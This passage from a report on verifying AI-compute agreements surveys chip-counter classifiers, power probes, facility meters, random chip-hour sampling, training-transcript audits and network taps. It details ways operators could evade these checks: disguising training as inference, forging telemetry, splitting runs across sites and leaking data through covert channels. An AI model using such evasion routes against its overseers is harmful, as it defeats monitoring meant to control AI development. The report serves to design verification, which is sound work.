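The classifier did better on larger jobs. When a disguised run used several chips, up to eight in one machine, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the run, partly because communication between the chips provided additional signals. Frontier training uses thousands of chips and needs even more communication, so it may be easier to recognise, but the experiment didn't go beyond a single machine. It also left out inference servers that handle many users at once, which is how commercial AI services normally run. The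 3.1% false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would wrongly flag the customers a verifier would most often be watching.

### When the operator controls the counters

All these figures depend on the counter readings being genuine. A cloud company checking on its customers can often assume they are, because a customer controls the programs it runs but not the underlying machine. A government checking a company that owns its chips can't assume this, and neither can a rival state, because the operator's software reads the counters and could report invented values or replay readings recorded from a harmless job.

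Rahman and Tajdari say that a trustworthy system would need three protections: a path from the counter to the monitoring program that the operator can't alter, signed messages from the chip to the verifier, and proof that the monitoring program is the original one. Current chips fall short of this standard. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. They add that attackers have repeatedly broken processors' protected modes for sensitive programs, and that Nvidia's own version is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

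An outside meter could expose some false readings. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to a smart plug. In the undisguised runs, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, so an operator who faked the power counter would have to explain why the two readings disagreed. During some disguised runs, the plug also picked up heavy activity elsewhere in the computer that the chip's counters had missed. But the test covered only one desktop, and a wall meter can't check a chip's memory readings.

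Monfared and colleagues use response times instead of the counters. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random puzzle and measures how long it takes to return a correct answer. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer. Different puzzles load different parts of the chip, including the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.

In another of their tests, the verifier stores a large block of random data in the chip's own fast memory, then at unpredictable moments asks for a calculation that needs the whole block. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection and the answer arrives late.

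Monfared and colleagues ran one of their puzzles on an older Nvidia chip, the T4, alongside language models of different sizes. A model with 7 billion parameters delayed the puzzle answers more than one with 1.1 billion. Both models were doing inference, so the result shows that the timing depends on how busy the chip is, but not that it can be used to recognise training. The researchers call the measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Some of the puzzles use a lot of power because the chip has to keep solving them.

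A verifier could still use these signals if the operator forged the counters, but only to answer a narrower question. They may suit chips the operator declares idle. If random data fills most of a chip's memory and the answers keep arriving on time, little room is left for a large model.

### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can also use its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables that supply power to a single H200, a chip similar to the H100 with more memory. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, so the reading does not rely on the chip's software. They sampled the signal 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time.

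Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 genuine recordings cover 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. Another random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested it each time on language models it had not learned from. This matters because a verifier would rarely have examples of a developer's newest model.

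The probe can't detect the once-a-second fluctuation because it filters out changes slower than 34 cycles a second, and a chip running alone has no other chips to wait for. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each iteration, which inference doesn't have. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, so the chip does less arithmetic and its current briefly becomes quieter.

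Gargiulo and Kulp made detection easier by arranging the training so that every five-second recording contained at least one complete update. If a run had longer iterations, a five-second recording could miss a complete update, and the verifier would need to record for longer.

The equipment could be much simpler. Accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, which is close to the sampling rate of ordinary digital audio.

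Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the remaining one 48–88% of the time, depending on how the experiment sampled the 17 models. Adding a rule that searches for traces of the parameter update raised the rate for that disguise to at least 98%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because they wrote the rule for this disguise, which resembles the one that Rahman and Tajdari had found hardest to detect.

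The disguises cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary training of the same model, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A developer racing a competitor might find that delay unacceptable, but a government with spare chips might tolerate it to keep a model secret.

Colossus 2 has about 440,000 chips, so inspectors could realistically fit probes to the cables of only a sample of them, and they would need to open the servers to do it. Nobody has shown that a detector built on one H200 works on another H200, let alone on a different model of chip.

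Precise recordings can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical emissions to recover a neural network's structure and even its parameters. Their own detector needs only 30 summary statistics from each recording, so a sealed device could perhaps calculate those on the spot and delete the recording, though both sides would have to trust the device.

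### Following the beat from the facility's meter

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes and would reveal less about any one computation. It would measure the combined load of every chip, so the regular rise and fall in power draw from a large training run should be noticeable.

Fluctuations in a training run's power draw are harder to detect when their frequency drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network connection can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the resulting drift. A standard test that looks for a strong fluctuation at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 59% when it typically strayed by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it strayed by 0.4.

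They therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. The software cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It looks for the best route through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A route gains points for strong fluctuations and loses points for moving to a different frequency.
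4. If the best route scores above a set threshold, the software reports training.

In simplified form:

score = average over frames of (strength at the chosen frequency − steps moved since the previous frame)

A training run scores well because its strongest frequency changes little from one frame to the next, even if it drifts far over five minutes. Inference also produces strong fluctuations, but their frequencies are unrelated from frame to frame, so a route that follows them has to jump between frequencies, and the penalties for those jumps cancel the gains.

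Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold to give a false alarm in 1% of simulated windows without a large training run. The tracker then detected every run with up to 0.4 cycles per second of drift, and 96% of runs at 1.5 cycles per second, the largest drift they tried. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The hourly readings that an electricity company might keep would therefore be useless for following the beat, and the chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari read once a second would follow it poorly. Their classifier must owe its success mostly to other patterns.

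Nobody has tested the tracker on a real facility. The training half of the simulation is based on published descriptions of real data centres, but it couldn't be checked closely because operators keep the detailed measurements private. The inference half is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues built it from the way serving software schedules its work and haven't compared it with measured traces. The meter method has only been simulated, while the counters and the cable probe have passed laboratory tests.

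Many data centres may also install batteries or other equipment to smooth their load for the sake of the grid. Equipment large enough to absorb the regular power swings of training would hide them from a meter on the grid side, even if the operator had nothing to conceal. The verifier would then need a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of 46 settings, which covered eight kinds of deliberate disguise at several strengths each. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. But a frontier training run lasts weeks, so an operator has to hide it through thousands of windows. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence over a simulated day, they detected 87% of the runs that used this disguise.

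Watching for longer would not catch all the remaining runs. In 25 of 200 such simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up over time, so the same test would probably never have flagged them. Runs varied greatly in how visible they were, and an operator who understood why might hide a run better than average.

Hiding also made the training less efficient. In small experiments with two versions of the disguise, a developer needed 93% more compute with one and 267% more with the other to reach the same model quality. The version that needed 267% more was also worse at hiding, and the test flagged every run that used it within six hours. Tuning the training settings reduced the other version's extra compute from 93% to 81%, so an operator who knew about both would need a little less than double the compute to hide training.

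That penalty comes from training a model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of text. By the six-times rule, this took about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 500 million times less than Llama 3.1 405B. Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether the penalty would be as large for frontier models.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means over a day

There are 288 five-minute windows in a day. If 1% of innocent windows raise an alarm, a data centre that never trains anything large will produce about three false alarms a day and have none on only about 6% of days. Across 500 such data centres, there would be more than 1,400 false alarms a day. If a verifier sent inspectors after each one, it would soon have too few inspectors, or the host governments would lose patience.

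Counting the alarms solves much of the problem. Suppose the verifier acts only when a site has at least ten flagged windows in one day:

| Share of windows flagged | Flagged windows per day | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no large training run) | 3 | 0.08% |
| 2% | 6 | 7% |
| 5% | 14 | 91% |
| 27% (strongest disguise, on average) | 78 | Nearly 100% |
| 96% (no disguise, largest drift) | 276 | Nearly 100% |

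The table shows why a disguise that hides a training run in most windows can still fail over a day. Even a run that the tracker flags in only 5% of windows would usually stand out. The tracker missed some disguised runs because they triggered an alarm in only 1% or 2% of windows, hardly more often than an innocent facility does.

Kimpson and colleagues tried a counting rule like this one but preferred a test that adds up the evidence window by window and can stop as soon as there is enough, because the verifier doesn't have to decide in advance how long to watch. They set it to raise false alarms on 0.1% of innocent sites, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A test with that setting, restarted every morning at 500 sites, would produce a false alarm about every other day, which is a manageable number of inspections.

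This arithmetic assumes that false alarms are independent, which they might not be in a real data centre. The tracker detects a regular cycle, and training isn't the only source of one. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a computing centre that runs a large batch of inference jobs in step, and they measured a slow oscillation caused by a single chip's power controller. They also built more elaborate classifiers and simulated five loads that had a similar cycle but trained no model. The classifiers labelled each of the five as training in at least 97% of recordings.

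A site with such a load would raise alarms constantly, and counting them would not clear the site of suspicion. Gravitational-wave researchers handle a similar problem by keeping a list of the known hums in their equipment. A verifier could make such a list for each data centre, but that would require on-site measurements. An alarm from the meter is therefore best treated as a reason to look more closely, through an inspection or a finer method such as monitoring the network between the chips.

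### The kind of work and the amount

A verifier who recognises training still doesn't know how large the run is. An agreement might allow small runs or fine-tuning of existing models, and the tracker would detect those too. Wasil and colleagues hoped that a verifier could estimate the FLOP performed at a site from its total energy use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well that would work against an operator trying to mislead the verifier.

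Researchers found that the energy used per operation varies too much to infer the amount of computation from electricity use. On an A100, Nvidia's data-centre chip before the H100, one operation used anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, but even within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy varied by a factor of two with the data and how the chip handled it.

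Kimpson and colleagues report the largest amount of hidden work that a perfect power meter couldn't rule out, divided by everything the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case this ratio is 1.16, so the meter rules out almost nothing. The ratio can exceed one because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule they constructed could still hide at least 0.41 by the same measure.

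With extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case. If this limit held for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the hidden work could still reach 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Power readings are therefore much better for determining when training happened than how much computation it used. To bound the size of a run, a verifier would have to combine the hours classified as training with the number of chips, or check the declared work in some other way.

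### A public archive of labelled telemetry

All three experiments had too little realistic data. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Kimpson and colleagues used none for their facility meter. The companies with the largest clusters have the right data but are unlikely to publish it with labels showing what each chip was doing. Independent researchers can label their own runs but can't afford large ones.

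One proposal is for publicly funded computing centres, which have both, to publish their chips' counter readings with a record of which job was running. Anyone could use this shared archive to build classifiers or try to defeat them. The suggested starting point is Switzerland, whose Alps cluster has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers have used it to develop Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are already public, so there would be less to protect. Readings from power probes and network monitors could follow. Gargiulo and Kulp have made a small start by releasing all 1,610 of their recordings.

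The archive could fill the most obvious gap in this research by showing whether large training runs match the models' assumptions. It could also supply real examples of workloads that might otherwise cause false alarms, such as batch inference and reinforcement learning. A few months of readings from a cluster like Alps would test the 1% false-alarm rate far better than any simulation.

A voluntary scheme would do much less against cheating. The counters could still be forged, and the centres that volunteered would be the ones nobody suspects. A company could also join and cite its membership as proof of good behaviour when arguing against stricter checks. Because the archive would be open, anyone trying to disguise training as inference could practise on the same data as the people trying to detect it.

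## Accounting for chip-hours by random sampling

Power readings can show when a data centre was training, but the size of the run also depends on how many chips took part. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes checking that total by examining only a few chips in detail. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the stock that a company or country has declared, and find out what each one had been doing. If a forbidden training run used a large share of the stock, even a small sample would probably include one of its chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022 that took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.)

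Shavit assumes that the prover will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing an inspection would therefore count against the prover, as in a financial audit.

### From the chip's memory to the inspector

The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) pauses the chip and copies the model parameters in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot, a short digital fingerprint, where the owner can't alter it. The owner keeps the snapshot itself.
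2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, which includes the data, the settings and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model). It gives the verifier only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run it came from. A computing cluster that both sides trust then re-runs parts of the training to check that the transcript really leads to those parameters.

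The snapshots have to be taken at random times, or the owner could swap in harmless parameters just before each one. Inspectors have to physically examine the chips because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, though usually only by damaging it in ways that are hard to hide. An owner who doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

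A chip in a large run holds only a slice of the model, but that slice contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on all the training so far. The owner would therefore struggle to invent an innocent run that produces the same slice. The owner could still try to report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that the verifier can regenerate from a short number the owner declares.

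### Checking the transcript

Re-running all of the training would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier needs tests that take less. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the task "proof of training data", in which the prover has to convince the verifier that a particular set of data produced a particular model.

The most direct test re-runs one segment. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains it on the data that the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Hardware noise usually prevents an exact match, so the verifier measures the gap:

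reproduction error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance the model moved in the segment

A small error is acceptable. A large one means that the transcript is wrong.

Another test uses memorisation and takes less compute. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The ninth checkpoint should therefore be unusually good at predicting the data that the transcript lists just before it. The verifier can test every segment this way with 1% of the data, and Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training.

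The prover also has to derive both the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. This is meant to stop the prover from searching for an innocent dataset that happens to lead to the forbidden model. Changing a single bit of the data changes the starting parameters and reshuffles the data, so the prover can't steer the result.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a version of GPT-2 that took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters. When they spliced two training runs together, the parameters jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before it. They then added fake intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the jump, but these failed the memorisation test.

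Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test a model's memory of texts it doesn't know about. Re-running a segment exposed the extra data even when it made up only 5% of that segment, but the verifier has to pick the right segment, so a modest addition to only a few segments would go undetected. This hardly matters for a cap on compute, since 5% extra data in one of GPT-2's 18 segments adds less than 0.3% to the total. It matters much more for a rule about what a model may learn, because a small amount of data can train in a hidden behaviour.

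Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap for today's models. The model generates its training data during training, so the prover can't commit to a dataset in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply. They also haven't ruled out combined forgeries or false reports of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Even a perfect proof would cover only the run in the transcript, so the verifier has to use random sampling to exclude a second run on other chips.

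### How many samples it takes

Suppose a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of all the chip-hours in the declared stock, and checking an hour from that run reveals the violation with probability *d*. One random sample then misses the run with probability 1 − *fd*. All *n* samples miss it with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, so:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 3.2% of that, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.32%.

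| Hidden run (FLOP) | Share of chip-hours | Samples for 95% detection, *d* = 1 | Samples for 95% detection, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32% | 8 | 17 |
| 10²⁵ | 3.2% | 91 | 183 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.32% | 921 | 1,844 |

For small shares, the number of samples needed is close to 3 ÷ (*fd*), so halving *d* doubles it. The method is attractive mainly because it needs so few samples, such as 91 for a site with 100,000 chips.

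In Shavit's scheme, inspectors sample whole chips and read everything in their logs. The value of *d* then depends partly on the chance that a sampled chip took a snapshot during the run. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, that chance is 95% for a chip that spent 30 days on the run (1 − e⁻³) and almost 100% for one that spent 90 days. *d* also depends on the chance that the verifier detects a forged transcript. If a tenth of the transcript's segments were false and the verifier re-ran ten at random, it would find a false one 65% of the time. Inspectors would then need to sample about 140 chips instead of 91 for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

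A violator would gain little by spreading the run over more chips so that each is less likely to take a snapshot during it. All 100,000 chips could do the same work in just under three days, and only a quarter of them would take a snapshot in that time. But because every chip would have worked on the run, inspecting 11 at random would be enough for a 95% chance of detection. Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer doesn't help much either, lowering the chance of detection by less than 5% even for a run that lasts a hundred times as long, provided the inspections continue throughout.

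Greater efficiency would help the violator more. If it could somehow run its chips at peak speed instead of 40% of peak, it would need only 1.3% of the chip-hours, and the verifier would need about 230 perfect samples. Using 8-bit arithmetic as well would raise the number of samples to about 460. Shavit assumes peak speed at 16 bits, to be safe.

Snapshots from early in a run are also poor evidence, because the run was still below the limit and the owner can answer with a truthful transcript. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier who wanted the same guarantee at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to set the limit at 5 × 10²⁴ and take about 180 perfect samples.

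Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to cover the whole world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, which is a guess, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number grows with the world's stock of chips, so the 50 million or so H100-equivalents that may exist by the end of 2026 would require nearly 390 inspectors, or about ten times as many for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

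### Samples that fail together

The formula treats each sample as an independent chance to catch the run. That is reasonable if *d* = 0.5 means that inspectors spot half of all forged logs. But it could also mean a 50% chance that the owner has found a forgery that works every time. In that case, 183 samples would catch the run only about 50% of the time instead of 95%, and thousands more would make no difference. This case seems more realistic for a state, which would probably disable the logging on every chip in the run once it had learnt to do so on one.

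Varying the tests reduces this risk. Shavit points out that the owner must commit to its transcript before learning how the verifier will check it, so verifiers could build up a secret collection of tests.

As with power readings, false alarms accumulate. If an honest owner's records can't be verified for one sample in a hundred, perhaps because someone lost a file, 91 samples have a 60% chance of including at least one failure. The verifier therefore needs a way to clear chips flagged by mistake.

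Exempting chips from logging would also weaken the method. The same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise neural-network training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips. In the example above, exempting a little over 3% of them would leave room for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Sampling also misses any undeclared chips.

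### Explaining every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart describe a broader approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and the verifier confirms the entries by re-running parts of some jobs, classifying others from power readings and checking that some chips were switched off. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

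In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million of those chip-hours at 40% utilisation. To rule out such a run, the operator would therefore have to account for almost 97% of the total, or 99.7% if the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart call this argument non-trivial, partly because the work in the register may not match the work the chips did. Their example is recomputation, in which chips repeat calculations to save memory. An operator could declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A cheating operator could declare a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, claim 50% recomputation without doing any, and use the spare capacity for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule limiting the ratio of operations performed to operations the model needs, but they expect that banning the extra operations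 altogether would make training much less efficient.

Baker and colleagues would count chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. They see a similar loophole in this method, because an operator might be able to complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its power signature the same.

Unequal hardware also creates slack. In the paper's simplified example, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator that declares 100 units of each job can claim that A fully occupied the first server and B fully occupied the second. If it actually swaps the jobs, each server is free half the time.

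Small classification errors also add up. Suppose the verifier accepts 200 million of the 216 million chip-hours as inference. If 4% of those were training, the verifier would have misclassified 8 million chip-hours, more than the forbidden run needs.

Unexplained hours at different sites also add up. Ten data centres that could each hide 10²⁴ FLOP can together hide 10²⁵, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could split a large run between sites that look innocuous on their own. The limit on unexplained hours therefore has to apply to a country's whole stock of chips. This is easier with random sampling, because inspectors can draw from all the sites at once and only the run's share of the total matters. Shavit suggests treating all the world's chip owners as one, in case several companies pool their chips.

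Sampling can also save the verifier from checking the whole register. If the verifier picks 91 chip-hours at random and all of them match their entries, it can be 95% confident that less than 3.2% of the chip-hours are falsely recorded, assuming the check is perfect.

Some chip-hours need no explanation because the chips couldn't have taken part in ordinary large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections are enough for answering text queries, but not for the constant exchange of results that ordinary large-scale training requires. One such group working alone for 90 days could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, whatever its operator claimed about recomputation. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. However, the limits might also rule out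 permitted work with images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections would make them less effective.

### What researchers have built since 2023

Shavit's chip log appears to still be at the idea stage. Even the H100 has no sealed record of its activity, as Monfared and colleagues noted in 2026, so the log would need new or modified hardware. Transcript checking is further along, and several groups have tested versions of it in the laboratory.

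The latest work, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), is for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check that the company did the work. The company records every training step and seals the records with hashes before it learns which steps the auditor will check. The auditor then restores a checkpoint and repeats the chosen steps. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a random audit caught a false report of how far the parameters had moved, and targeted checks caught skipped steps.

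In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps and matched the originals to the last bit. When results match exactly, the verifier doesn't have to tolerate small differences that a cheater could exploit.

Xia and colleagues' detection rates are close to those from the formula above. With 10 false steps among 200, checking 10 at random finds at least one 41% of the time, and the formula gives 40%. They also tried to save effort by focusing on steps with unusual reported values. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests for false learning rates, but increased it by 38% when they were looking for skipped steps, which mostly looked normal. They also chose the number of checks knowing where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A treaty verifier would probably do better with plain random sampling.

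ReplayAudit serves a client who worries that the company did less training than it declared, whereas a treaty verifier worries that the company did more. An undeclared run wouldn't appear in the sealed records, so the verifier would still need chip logs or a full account of the chip-hours. The auditor also sees the model and the data, which a rival state is unlikely to allow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which spot-checks both fine-tuning and inference, argues that even modest sampling deters cheating because a single detection destroys the client's trust. Losing trust may not deter a government that cares more about having the model than about being caught.

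*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a similar system on the training of whole language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The system records a fingerprint of the model at every update and repeats a random sample of the updates. It slowed training of the 2-billion-parameter model by up to 19%. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one. The system is meant to make research papers easier to trust, and its practical version assumes that the trainer can't reverse-engineer the scrambled software that signs the records. That assumption may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, but a state could put far more effort into breaking the software.

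Researchers disagree about how well this would carry over to frontier models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) says that frontier training isn't deterministic, so the same code and data produce different parameters each time, and that earlier methods of proving training aren't robust enough. The exact repeats in ReplayAudit suggest that developers could avoid the randomness, but nobody has shown this for a run on thousands of chips. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that a verifier who knows the key details of how a modern system ran can reproduce its output exactly. This could help confirm the inference hours in an operator's register.

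Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster. But *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes early practical versions for training as largely limited to demonstration models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is 40,000 times larger. zkLLMPoT proves claims about a finished model, such as how well it does on test data, but these claims don't reveal how much compute was used to train the model.

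For now, rival states would still need a cluster that both trust with their most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests disconnecting it from the outside world and perhaps building one for each type of chip. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". They estimated in 2024 that it would take one to five years to develop the ability to re-run parts of declared work.

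## Recording and rechecking individual computations

Shavit's sampling scheme needs a sealed log inside each chip, which current chips don't have. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's network cables instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that either state would cheat if it expected to get away with it. The verifier holds a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the monitored servers, and can later pick any piece of work and have it redone. This system could show which model answered which question, whereas a power meter can at best show that a chip was running inference.

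### One request, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, and the request goes to a monitored data centre.

1. The request reaches a group of servers over a network cable, and the answer leaves over the same cable, roughly one token at a time. A device called a network tap copies these signals along with everything else on the line, such as file transfers and other customers' requests.
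2. The tap doesn't interpret the traffic. It divides it into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group.
3. Only the hashes leave the site. The operator of the data centre and the verifier both store them and note when they arrived.
4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a manifest that lists what each stretch of hashes contains, such as "the answer to request 5,012".
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and one of them happens to cover this answer. The operator has to bring the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, with the model and the settings it used.
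6. These computers hash the traffic again to check that it is the original. They then run the model on the same request to see whether it gives the same answer.
7. They apply the test that both sides agreed on, such as whether the model is on an approved list. If the work passes, only the hashes that the verifier asked about leave the sealed environment.

The operator can't alter the traffic afterwards, because different traffic would produce a different hash. If it can't supply traffic that matches, it fails the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the model or a component may have been faulty. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation, but that an operator who cheats could use bugs as an excuse. The two sides would need to agree on how to investigate mismatches,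 and the paper doesn't specify a procedure.

The verifier can also recheck old records with newer software, so a cheater would have to pass tests written after the work was done.

Training is harder to record than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so the verifier only has to tap the cables that connect them to the outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its much faster internal network. Engineers don't yet know whether simple optical taps work well enough at those speeds.

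### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

A verifier has no reason to trust a tap that the operator built, and the operator won't want the verifier's equipment to read customers' messages. One solution would be a chip that both sides trust, but Cankaya recommends that researchers give developing one a low priority. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

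In this design, both sides need to trust only simple optical parts that they can inspect. The most important is a splitter, made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. The verifier supplies the tap, and a splitter on the tap's output gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests that the tap only collect evidence, which would keep it simple enough to inspect, and that a separate cluster do the complicated checks.

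A tap could still be used to hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator converts the pulses into an electrical signal and resends it with its own laser and timing. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

The sealed environment contains at least three computers from different supply chains. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts yet another. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves the environment unless their results match.

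Rerunning a large model also takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to vet fully. Each side therefore uses a small, simple computer to give the AI chip its instructions. This computer passes on the customer's request but not the answer the operator claims the model gave. A sabotaged chip can't copy that answer, so it has to do the calculation to produce a match.

The hashes can also reveal secrets if each one covers too little text, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. If the tap hashed every token separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and match each recorded hash to its token. Longer passages are much harder to guess, but a specialised chip can compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If each token has 1,000 plausible successors, that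 is enough to try about half of all plausible seven-token sequences (1,000⁷ = 10²¹). Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many messages.

### What could still get past the tap

A tap on the outer cables is meant to stop the results of a hidden computation from leaving, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself. Its security therefore depends on how many bits per second the operator can send past it undetected.

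Network packets have spare fields that could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting these fields with random numbers and releasing the packets on a fixed schedule. Neither side can choose the random numbers, because each commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

The answers themselves can leak much more data. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how the software groups the calculations, so a rerun may not reproduce every word. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can encode a message in its choice among acceptable words. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This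 is a worst case, in which the chips run at full capacity and the operator controls every answer.

Rerunning the computations exactly would close the channel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also by Cankaya, argues that exact reruns needn't slow the original work if the operator records details such as how many requests the chips processed together. The demonstration used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the rerun software isn't yet optimized for speed.

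The operator could also send signals by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to limit such channels to less than about a thousand bits a second, through shielding and jamming, than to eliminate them. At a thousand bits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending out a page of text would take less than half a minute. The system would therefore be much better at keeping a forbidden model inside than at keeping in a short, valuable answer produced by that model. To catch hidden work of this kind, the verifier would also need to check how busy the chips were.

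### Costs and tests so far

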